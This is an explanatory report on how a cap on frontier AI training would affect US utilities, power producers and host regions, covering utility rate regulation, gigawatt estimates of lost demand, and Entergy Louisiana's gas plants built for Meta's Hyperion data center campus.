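# Utilities, power developers and host regions with a stake in continued AI data center construction

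## How electricity for data centers is built, paid for and regulated

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers. The largest ones under construction for artificial intelligence will use as much electricity as a big city. AI companies own or rent the servers, while electric utilities build the power lines, power companies build or reopen plants, state governments waive taxes to attract the projects, and counties plan their budgets around the revenue. Many of these commitments run for decades, and the organizations making them assume that AI will keep using more electricity.

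Governments might decide to slow AI data center construction, for example through an international training cap, which is an agreed limit on the computing that developers may use to train an AI model. Companies other than AI developers, and other groups, could also lose from a slowdown. Who they are and whether they could block such an agreement depend largely on how Americans pay for electricity, because the rules that let a company profit from a new power plant also help determine who pays when the plant's main customer leaves.

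### How much electricity data centers use

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of the rate at which a customer draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity used by drawing one megawatt for one hour. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Utilities have to size plants and wires for peak demand, so construction costs depend on peak megawatts, while fuel costs depend on the megawatt-hours generated.

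E3's *Large Load Economics* (2026) defines a customer's load factor as its average load divided by its peak load. A data center that peaks at 1 GW and runs at a load factor of 80% uses 0.8 GW × 8,760 hours, or about 7 TWh, in a year. An office district with the same peak uses far less because it empties at night, but it needs wires of the same size. Steady use is one reason utilities like data centers as customers.

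Data centers use 4–5% of US electricity today, according to *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) from EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses shipments of servers and chips to estimate data center electricity use at 192 TWh in 2024 and 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8% of national use. The range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, depending on how many chips are shipped, how long they last and how heavily they are used. None of the scenarios includes a change in regulation, such as a training cap.

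Using 649 TWh a year means drawing 74 GW on average. Smith and colleagues translate this into 148 GW of grid connections, because data centers use only about half of the capacity they request. Headline figures for the same forecast can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they give average draw or connection capacity. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, at 64.4 GW in 2025 and projects about 183 GW in 2030. It expects Virginia to reach 16.6 GW and Texas 13.5 GW in 2026.

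In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data center power demand in 2035 to 194 GW, from 106 GW seven months earlier (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). A second, chip-based BloombergNEF model projects 207 GW as early as 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*).

Forecasts of data centers' electricity use depend heavily on how many announced projects are real. EPRI projects that data centers will use 9% of US electricity in 2030 if most projects now under construction open, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. The share rises to 13% if developers finish everything under construction, three quarters of the projects in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. In November 2026, James Burke, the chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said that speculation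 by developers had inflated the queues of customers waiting for a connection (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Even so, data centers' share of US electricity would roughly double from today's level in EPRI's low case.

### What a regulated utility may charge

Three quarters of US customers buy from investor-owned utilities, which hold a local monopoly and in exchange accept state control of their prices, as Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) explain in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*. A state commission works out the utility's revenue requirement, the total that it may collect from customers in a year:

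revenue requirement = (rate base × allowed return) + depreciation + operating costs + taxes

The rate base is the value of the plant and wires that customers have not yet paid off. The allowed return is a percentage that covers interest for lenders and profit for shareholders, and each group supplies about half of the money. Customers repay the original investment through yearly depreciation charges. Utilities add operating costs, such as wages and fuel, to bills without a profit margin.

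In a simple example, a power plant costs $1 billion and shareholders put up half. They earn 9.84%, the average return on equity that commissions granted electric utilities in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). The example assumes that lenders supply the other half at 5.5% interest, the plant lasts 30 years, income tax is 21%, and running the plant costs $30 million a year before fuel. The blended return is 7.67%.

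| First year | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 1,000 × 7.67% | 76.7 |
| Depreciation | 1,000 ÷ 30 | 33.3 |
| Operating costs | assumed | 30.0 |
| Income tax | 49.2 × 0.21 ÷ 0.79 | 13.1 |
| Revenue requirement | | 153.1 |

Shareholders receive $49.2 million of the return. The tax line is needed because 9.84% is an after-tax figure, so the utility has to collect enough to pay the tax and still have $49.2 million left. In the second year the rate base falls to $966.7 million and the return to $74.1 million, and the utility's earnings keep falling a little each year if it stops building.

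### Why utilities like to build

A utility's shareholders earn a return on plants and wires but not on fuel or wages. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that a utility has an incentive to spend too much on capital if its commission sets that return higher than investors would have accepted. If the shareholders in the example would have accepted 7.84% but are allowed 9.84%, they collect an extra $10 million a year on each $500 million plant. The company therefore has a reason to prefer the plant to a cheaper option that needs less capital, such as buying power from someone else or paying customers to use less at peak hours. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the distortion grows when a state lets the utility charge customers for a plant still under construction.

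The incentive exists only if the allowed return exceeds investors' actual cost of capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis studied four decades of US rate cases and found a gap of one to five percentage points over the past three decades, depending on the benchmark. They also found that utilities delay new cases when the existing return suits them. The latest version of their paper (2026) associates one extra percentage point of return on equity with 2–4% more capital, and estimates that excess returns cost consumers $7 billion a year. *Ratemaking for a Reliable Grid* (2026), from the infrastructure think tank Aii, observes that allowed returns have drifted down for two decades and concludes that they do not appear to be pushing bills up. Both findings can be true, because the cost of capital fell further than allowed returns for much of that time.

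The evidence for data centers is weaker than the theory. In the 2025 draft, most of the $7 billion came from the generous return itself and only a modest part from extra building, which in electricity was mainly in local distribution grids. This is good evidence that utilities welcome customers who need a new power plant, but weak evidence that they build plants nobody needs.

Utilities "are eager to bring data centers to town", according to *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers* (Cappers, 2026), a Berkeley Lab researcher's briefing for Montana legislators. Investor-owned utilities plan to spend at least $1.4 trillion on plant and wires by 2030, according to *Utility Bills Are Rising* (PowerLines, 2026). One of the largest, American Electric Power, raised its investment plan by 30% in October 2026 and reported contracts for 84 GW of large loads, according to *AEP increases investment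 plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). The 84 GW is more than S&P Global's total for all data centers in the country in 2025.

### What a commission can refuse

A utility has an opportunity to recover its costs but is not guaranteed to. In a prudence review, the commission asks whether managers made a reasonable decision given what they knew at the time. It also checks whether the asset is "used and useful", meaning that it serves customers. The commission can disallow a cost that fails either test, and shareholders then absorb the loss. Typical examples are overruns from bad management and spending on a plant much larger than any sensible forecast called for.

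It is hard to decide who should pay for a plant that looked prudent when the utility ordered it but then lost its customer. Cappers asks whether it should be the data center, the other ratepayers or the shareholders, and leaves the question open. A training cap could create this situation. A utility would have a strong claim to prudence if it had signed contracts before negotiations on a cap began, and presumably a weaker one if it kept ordering turbines during them.

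Commissions rarely reject a utility's rate request outright. PowerLines found that they approved 58% of the money utilities requested in 2023 and 2024, and rejected only two of 83 requests from 2025, with nearly half still pending at the start of 2026. These figures cover all kinds of rate requests, so they only loosely indicate how commissions would treat an idle power plant. Commissions may also be getting stricter. Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* (2026) lists wider prudence reviews and disallowances among the signs that affordability now weighs more in their decisions.

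### Who covers a shortfall

The timing makes shortfalls likely. Cappers notes that a developer can build a data center in two or three years, while the grid construction needed to serve it takes three to eleven. The utility therefore often has to start spending before the customer pays a bill. The plant in the example also takes 30 years to pay off, while Smith and colleagues assume that an AI chip runs for five.

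If the data center closes after those first five years, $833 million of the plant's cost remains in the rate base. This is a stranded cost, the part of an investment not yet recovered when the demand for it disappears. In the sixth year the formula would yield about $108 million for return, depreciation and tax, even with the plant idle. A utility with a million other customers could ask the commission to charge each of them $108 that year. In practice it would sell some of the power elsewhere and collect what it could from the departing customer.

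How much a utility could collect increasingly depends on large-load tariffs, which are prices and conditions that apply only to very large customers. These tariffs can require collateral, exit fees or payment for a minimum share of the contracted capacity, whether or not the customer uses it. Lindemann and Haynes (2026), in *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*, counted 77 approved or proposed tariffs and service rules at 60 utilities in 36 states. Regulators approved 29 such tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, so most have not yet been through a serious slump in demand.

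An independent power producer such as Vistra has no captive customers, and no commission sets its revenue requirement. It sells power at market prices or under contract. If it builds the same $1 billion plant and the data center never opens, its shareholders and lenders take the loss, minus whatever a long-term contract obliges the buyer to pay. In return, nobody caps its profit. When demand rises faster than supply, the producer earns more from plants it already owns, partly through auctions that pay owners to have their plants available in a future year.

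This gives the two kinds of company different reasons to dislike a training cap. The producer would lose money on plants it has already paid for. The utility might recover its past spending in full and still lose the rate-base growth its investors are counting on.

Data centers can raise or lower other customers' electricity rates. ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, a primer by consultants at the Brattle Group, explains that existing customers' rates tend to fall if a new customer brings in more revenue than it costs to serve, and to rise if it brings in less. Spare capacity and an accurate forecast help keep rates down. Results so far look unfavorable in at least some places. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) describes a study in which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers on four US grids paid $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25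 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. They also estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices by nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up only 30% to 50% of a household bill, so the percentage effect on bills is smaller.

### The groups with a stake

State and local interests do not always match. The Kansas Health Institute found state policy caught between economic development and local worries about health and the environment, as Walton (2026), in *US data center electricity use could more than double by 2030*, reported. Six groups matter most in the cases that follow:

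- Regulated utilities gain a larger rate base, and lose whatever a commission disallows.
- Independent power producers gain higher prices and new contracts, and bear the loss themselves if demand falls short.
- States gain investment and some tax revenue, and many give up sales tax on the equipment to get it.
- Counties collect property tax on buildings and servers, and put up with the noise, the land use and the power lines.
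- Construction unions gain a few years of work on each campus, and little once it opens.
- Other ratepayers get lower bills if data centers pay more than it costs to serve them, and higher bills if they pay less or leave early.

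## How much electricity demand a cap on frontier training would remove

A training cap would hurt utilities, power producers and host regions only if it led data centers to draw less electricity or companies to build fewer of them. That depends on what the cap forbids. AI developers use their computers mainly for training, which creates a new model, and inference, which runs a finished model for users. Frontier training, which produces the most capable new models, accounts for only part of the electricity use, and a cap could leave the rest unrestricted.

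### Three designs for a cap

The simplest design is a ceiling on the computing in any one training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors to approve smaller runs above 10²². *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists ceilings of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a moratorium that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

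These ceilings are far below the amount of computing now used to train frontier models. xAI used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, released in early 2025, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). That is 400 times the limit in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because algorithms improve, so the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year.

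The same team calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, a campus with 100,000 of them would get there in under three hours. Such a ceiling removes the main reason to connect so many chips on one site, but a developer could still keep them all running with thousands of smaller runs. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would lead toward superintelligence.

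Another design limits how much computing anyone may gather in one place, or how much exists in total. The same draft would require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that inspectors can visit. This rule is for monitoring and doesn't limit the size of data centers. Large ones could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into bigger facilities, which would slightly increase the load at large campuses. The draft includes a limit on total computing only as an option. The treaty's council, initially the United States and China, could restrict chip production to replacing old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications".

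The bluntest design is a halt to construction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one for the United States in March 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*), and a House version followed in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The Senate bill before the U.S. Congress would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including projects already under way, until new laws deal with AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 MW with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. Existing data centers could keep operating. The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centers to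 countries without comparable laws, which would give other governments a reason to pass them.

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced another kind of bill, which would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no limit on computing. The effect on electricity demand would depend on how officials defined advanced development, and above all on whether they included research as well as the training of finished models.

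### What frontier developers use their computing for

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates AI developers' computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. It draws on developers' disclosures of power capacity, financial filings, analysts' estimates and a study of large data centers. The median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI (now SpaceXAI), or about 6.1 million in total. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies also use AI chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The 90% range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million.

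The world total is also uncertain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but buyers need time to install them. If every chip was already running, the five developers used 31% of them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the share was 38%, and if it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share was 51%. Smaller developers, image generators, biology models and recommendation systems probably use most of the rest, and a cap on frontier training would barely affect them.

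Less is known about how developers divide their computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, based on documents OpenAI showed to investors that year. Research and training took more than 70% of that total, although the figures leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. In 2025 OpenAI's split was roughly even. Both splits predate the 2026 surge in demand for coding and agent work, which has probably moved the balance further toward inference.

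The final run that produces a finished model accounts for a small share of what a developer spends on computing for research and training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the chip hours behind each released model's final run from its FLOP, priced them at market rents, and compared the result with the company's total for that spending. Final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers, in periods covering parts of 2024 and 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably use a somewhat larger share of the electricity than of the spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments.

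Even a very large run uses little electricity by a power company's standards. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.31 TWh, to train Grok 4, a model from July 2025:

246 million H100-hours × 0.7 kW per chip × 2.03 for other hardware × 1.2 for cooling and power losses × 0.75 for average instead of peak draw ≈ 310 GWh

A 1 GW data center at an 80% load factor would use that much in about 16 days. The chip-hour count is based on vague public statements by xAI, so the estimate is rough.

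However, the peak power that training runs need is growing quickly. In August 2025, EPRI put the largest runs at 100–150 MW each and projected 1–2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Less than a year later, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, that a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. The projection for all US AI data centers in 2030 also rose, from more than 50 GW to 100 GW. All of these projections extend past trends and assume that no government intervenes.

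### An estimate in gigawatts

A rough estimate of the load that a cap would remove needs four numbers:

load removed = AI power capacity × frontier developers' share × research-and-training share × share of that work the cap forbids

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts worldwide AI power capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. The three cases below use that figure as their baseline.

| | Low | Middle | High |
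|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI capacity, end of 2025 | 30 GW | 30 GW | 30 GW |
| Frontier developers' share | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| Research-and-training share | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Share the cap forbids | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Load removed | 0.4 GW | 2.9 GW | 10.7 GW |

The low case assumes that the cap stops only final training runs and that inference has already grown to 60% of developers' computing. The high case assumes that the cap stops all research and training, and that developers divide their computing as OpenAI did in 2024. The draft treaty would come closer to the high case because it combines a very low ceiling with a ban on research.

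The middle case assumes a cap that stops final runs and large experiments but permits small ones. Its 50% figure is a guess because Epoch AI's figures do not break down developers' experiments by size.

The middle case may also be too high because it assumes too much capacity for the five developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW and, by OpenAI's estimate, Anthropic had 1.4 GW, which works out to about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent. At this rate the five developers would have had about 7 GW, rather than the 11.4 GW that 38% of 30 GW implies. Other owners probably have older chips that need more electricity for the same work. Starting from 7 GW lowers the middle case to about 1.7 GW.

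Even if all 2.9 GW were in the United States, it would be less than 5% of the 64.4 GW that S&P Global counted for US data centers in 2025.

These inputs are a year old. Ostrovsky reports that the power needs of AI data centers have been doubling roughly every year, which would put the three cases at about 0.7, 6 and 21 GW at the end of 2026 if the percentages have stayed the same. The percentages have probably changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing capacity faster than the rest of the industry, which raises the frontier developers' share, while the growth of inference lowers the part that goes to research and training.

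### Freed chips can serve users

The calculation assumes chips go idle when a cap stops the work they were doing. But their owners would have a strong incentive to use them for inference instead, and the draft treaty explicitly lets existing models keep running. If owners did so, the immediate drop in electricity demand could be close to zero.

Inference has recently grown fast enough to absorb the chips that a cap on training would free. Applying OpenAI's spending split to its year-end capacity suggests that its inference computing grew about eightfold in 2025, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 870,000. Another doubling would have used all its research and training chips. Chips were still scarce in the spring of 2026, when Epoch AI reported that rents for AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic had just agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data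 center where xAI trained Grok 4, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic may be training models there too, so the deal shows only that a training campus can find a new tenant when chips are scarce.

The best reason to doubt that a training cap would shut down many existing data centers seems to be that chips already paid for could be worth running even in a glut. On the assumptions behind the Grok 4 estimate, one H100 draws about 1.3 kW on average, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At the power prices Epoch AI assumes, 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 10 to 26 cents an hour. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2024 and 2025, so rents would have to fall by roughly 90% before the electricity cost more than the chip earned, leaving aside staff and maintenance.

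The argument depends on people continuing to buy more of a product that has stopped improving. Some of the demand in 2026 arose because new models could do work that earlier ones could not, and it is hard to know how long demand would keep growing without new models.

The pattern of electricity use would also change. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* contrasts a large training run, which keeps many chips busy in one place, with AI agents' work, which can involve many smaller and more variable jobs on different systems. A campus that switched to inference could keep its full grid connection but buy less electricity.

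A cap might also extend to inference. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues argued for acting early because, once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well. Models have become much more capable since then. If negotiators decided that some existing models were too dangerous to run, the lost electricity demand could exceed the high case, which excludes inference.

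### Growth that would not happen

A utility that has ordered a power plant for 2030 needs the next data center campus to open, as well as existing data centers to stay busy. A cap on frontier training could prevent that campus from opening even if all existing chips kept running.

Assuming half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States, US AI data centers have about 30 GW today, and reaching Ostrovsky's 100 GW in 2030 would add another 70 GW. A cap that cut this growth by a quarter would remove 17.5 GW of expected load, and one that cut it by half would remove 35 GW. Even 17.5 GW is about three times the worldwide middle case for the end of 2026.

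A cut of that size is plausible because developers are committing money based on models they have not yet built. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the company's filing for its stock market listing and puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash on hand. Future customers and investors would have to supply the rest. Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which a strict cap would forbid. Lenders would presumably reassess any data center whose tenant had lost its plan for growth.

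The design of a cap matters more for future growth in demand than for today's load. A ceiling on each training run would end the race to build bigger training clusters but leave room for more inference. A halt to construction would remove all of the growth but none of the existing load, the reverse of a training ban. The Senate bill would also stop "upgrading", a term its moratorium section does not define. If replacing worn-out chips counts as upgrading, demand would shrink as the old chips failed.

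A fixed ceiling on total computing power could make power companies' sales to data centers fall rather than level off, because the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI. If governments froze the world's computing power and owners replaced each chip after five years, the new chips would need 1 ÷ 1.4⁵, or 19%, of the electricity to do the same work. A load of 30 GW would fall to about 6 GW. The optional production limit in the draft treaty could have this effect if the council set it in units of computing power and allowed little expansion. A ceiling on megawatts would protect electricity sales much better, but it would defeat much of the cap's purpose by letting computing power keep growing.

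A cap would not, however, be responsible for all the growth that failed to arrive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, keeping up their recent pace would require that spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Some of the plants that utilities are planning for 2030 could therefore lack customers even without a treaty.

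### Why single campuses are more exposed

The loss of demand would fall unevenly across utilities, which national totals don't show. According to EPRI, xAI's Memphis cluster already accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand when its peak capacity was about 150 MW. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so later campuses can make up a much larger part of their utility's business.

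Suppose a utility with a peak demand of 10 GW has agreed to supply a 2 GW training campus, and 0.5 GW of it is running when a cap takes effect. The developer switches the finished buildings to inference and cancels the rest. The canceled 1.5 GW is less than 1% of the 183 GW that S&P Global expects data centers to draw nationally in 2030, but it is 15% of the utility's current peak demand, and the plant to serve it may be half built.

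The developer might well cancel this campus before others. Companies put several gigawatts on one site so that all the chips can work on the same training run, and a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would make that ability useless. Inference can run on much smaller groups of chips, so a developer that needed more inference capacity could choose from many locations and would probably prefer sites with cheap power and finished buildings. A remote campus without its chips would have few advantages besides its grid connection.

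Developers could spread the risk by dividing a training run among several sites, so that a cap would affect more utilities but harm each one less. EPRI notes that developers have already synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. But Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, so for the next few years the risk falls mostly on utilities building for one very large customer, as Entergy Louisiana is for Meta's Hyperion campus.

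## Entergy Louisiana's gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus

Entergy Louisiana, a regulated utility with 1.1 million customers, wants to build ten gas power plants, mainly to supply Meta's Hyperion data center campus. Meta is building the campus in Richland Parish, a struggling rural county in northeast Louisiana. Together the plants could supply more than six times the peak demand of New Orleans. State regulators have approved three of them and plan to vote on the other seven on December 16, 2026. If all ten are built, Hyperion would be an anchor load, a customer so large that a utility's finances depend on it.

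### From three plants to ten

Meta announced the campus in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta promised to invest $10 billion and create 500 permanent jobs, and that Entergy planned three gas plants costing about $3 billion. By February 2025, shares in the utility's parent, Entergy Corporation, had reached record highs.

The elected Louisiana Public Service Commission approved the three 754 MW plants by a 4–1 vote on August 20, 2025. Entergy put their cost at $3.2 billion and its total investment, including power lines and other equipment, at about $5 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The commission had planned to vote in October but voted early at Entergy's request. Entergy also skipped the usual competitive bidding. Its vice president for regulatory affairs, Larry Hand, told the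 commissioners that the company had to move fast to win Meta's business.

The vote covered only the first part of the campus. A month earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced that Hyperion would grow to 5 GW, about twice the size in the regional grid operator's planning documents. On March 25, 2026, Entergy applied for approval of more power plants and lines, according to a legal notice in the Madison Journal (2026). That week, Entergy announced an agreement with Meta that includes seven more gas plants, batteries, and about 240 miles of 500-kilovolt line, which is used to carry power across a state.

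The second round is far more expensive. Paul Arbaje, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental group that opposes the plants, puts the projects now before the commission at more than $15 billion. The seven plants account for $12.9 billion of this (Arbaje 2026, *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks*), or about $2,450 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,410 for the first three. Entergy applied under the commission's new fast-track procedure, the Lightning Amendment, so it does not have to prove that its plan is the cheapest way to serve Meta.

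Opponents have had trouble checking whether Meta needs this much power. Meta is not a party to the case, and when opponents asked Entergy for evidence, the utility referred them to Meta's own statements. A judge at the commission ordered Meta to substantiate its figures for jobs and power demand, but in August the commissioners voted three to one to overrule the judge (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). The day before, *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) had revealed that Hand twice wrote or edited commissioners' motions, including one in Meta's favor.

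The seven plants also face court challenges. Landowners on the route of the new power lines have sued the commission over its fast-track approvals and say Entergy is threatening to take land by eminent domain (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines*). *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reported on December 2 that opponents had asked a judge to stop the December 16 vote, arguing that the commission adopted the fast-track procedure without telling the public.

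### Who pays under the two contracts

| | First three plants | Next seven plants |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Approved August 2025 | Vote due December 16, 2026 |
| Capacity | 2,262 MW | 5,278 MW |
| Estimated cost of the plants | $3.2 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Length of the electricity contract | 15 years, with up to three 5-year extensions | 20 years |
| Time to pay off the plants | 30 years | 20 years for four plants, 32 for three |
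| Benefit to other customers, according to Entergy | $650 million over 15 years | About $2 billion over 20 years |

Both contracts set minimum charges, which Meta's side would owe even if the campus used little electricity, for example because a training cap left half of it idle in 2032. Consultants to the commission's staff said the minimum in the first contract would cover the full cost of the three plants while the contract lasts.

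The minimum charges don't cover some costs. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, reported that all Entergy customers will pay for a $550 million power line. Customers also share fuel costs through a separate charge on every bill. That charge includes pipeline fees and about $10.3 million a year in major maintenance at each of the seven new plants. Meta's share is based on how much electricity it uses. Pipeline fees stay the same however much gas the plants burn, so if the campus used less electricity than Entergy expects, other customers would cover more of those fees.

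The protection is weaker if Meta leaves. The first contract includes a termination fee for the initial 15 years. The amount is not public, but it does not cover the full cost of the project. The commission's staff and Entergy tried to negotiate a fee that would, but Meta refused. Entergy's lawyer conceded before the 2025 vote that there might be "a little bit of a gap" if construction ran over budget and Meta left early.

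When the second contract ends after 20 years, four of the plants will be about 90% paid off. The other three, in Pointe Coupee Parish in the south of the state, will have more than a decade of payments left. Entergy expects to have recovered about 75% of the cost of the plants and batteries by the end of the contract. Arbaje calculates that the remaining 25% comes to $3.4 billion, or about $3,100 per customer.

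The second contract also lets Entergy ask for the plants to have "retained generator" status if Meta ends the contract before the 20 years are up. That status would allow Entergy to charge other customers for whatever remains unpaid. Entergy would have a reason to ask, because its shareholders earn about 9.7% on plants that stay in the rate base. If Meta left when all seven plants were ten years old, about $7.5 billion would remain under straight-line depreciation, before any payment from Meta.

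### Meta's sale of most of the campus

In October 2025, two months after the first approval, Meta announced that it had moved the campus into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital put in about $3 billion for an 80% stake, and Meta kept 20%. The venture, Beignet Investor, had registered as a company on the day of the commission's vote. It issued $27.3 billion in bonds that mature in 2049 and took over Laidley, the Meta subsidiary that had signed the electricity contract.

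Meta now rents the campus. Its first lease runs for four years from 2029, and it can renew for up to 20 years in total. If Meta leaves, Beignet has to try to sell the campus. Meta has promised to pay the difference if the price is too low to repay the bondholders and give Blue Owl a modest profit.

Entergy's customers have a different and weaker guarantee. Meta promised Entergy that it would cover part of what Laidley owes under the electricity contract, up to a cap. In January 2026, a lawyer for two groups opposed to the plants, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the commission to investigate whether the guarantee still held. Miller (2026) argued in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* that Meta had signed it as Laidley's parent but was no longer the parent. The commission declined to investigate,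 according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

Part of the motion overstates the danger. Miller writes that Meta can walk away after four years instead of 15, but the lease and the electricity contract are separate. Meta can stop renting from Beignet in 2033, and Laidley will still owe Entergy the minimum charges or the termination fee. A guarantee also usually stays in force when the guarantor sells the company it covers, although this depends on the wording. Entergy told the commission it had a legal opinion on the guarantee but never filed the opinion.

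The motion is more convincing on whether Laidley could pay. In an attachment, Catherine Kunkel, an energy consultant who testified for the same groups, points out that Beignet owns nothing except the campus. She could not establish whether Entergy or the bondholders would be paid first. If Meta left because demand for AI had collapsed, Beignet would lose its tenant just as the campus became hard to sell, and Entergy might have to rely on Meta's capped guarantee.

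On the other hand, the promise to investors makes it expensive for Meta to leave. An exit in 2033 could cost Meta billions of dollars, so it would have good reason to keep using the campus for inference or find another tenant. An exit in 2041, when the third four-year lease ends, is probably more worrying. According to The Lens, Meta's payments for the first three plants also end that year.

### How much would be left to pay

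With straight-line depreciation, which spreads a plant's cost evenly over its life, the part of the first three plants' cost not yet recovered is:

remaining cost = $3.2 billion × (1 − years of payments ÷ 30)

The last column of the table shows what Entergy might charge in the first year after Meta left. The calculation is the same as for the idle $1 billion plant in the first section, but with Entergy's 9.7% return on equity.

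| Meta leaves after | Remaining cost | Per Entergy customer | First-year charge per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $2.67 billion | $2,424 | $312 |
| 10 years | $2.13 billion | $1,939 | $269 |
| 15 years | $1.60 billion | $1,455 | $226 |
| 20 years | $1.07 billion | $970 | $183 |

These figures are upper limits for the three plants at their original price, because they assume that Entergy collects nothing from Meta and finds no other use for the plants. Dividing the cost equally among customers also overstates what a household would pay, since a refinery uses thousands of times as much electricity as a household. The charge after 15 years would be about $249 million, or 7.5% of the roughly $3.3 billion a year, excluding fuel, that Entergy Louisiana was collecting from customers in 2025.

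The 15-year row matters most because a customer that leaves after five or ten years owes a termination fee, while one that lets the contract expire owes nothing more. Kunkel asked the commission to insist on a 25-year contract, which would have cut the unprotected amount from $1.6 billion to about $530 million (Kunkel (2025), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel*).

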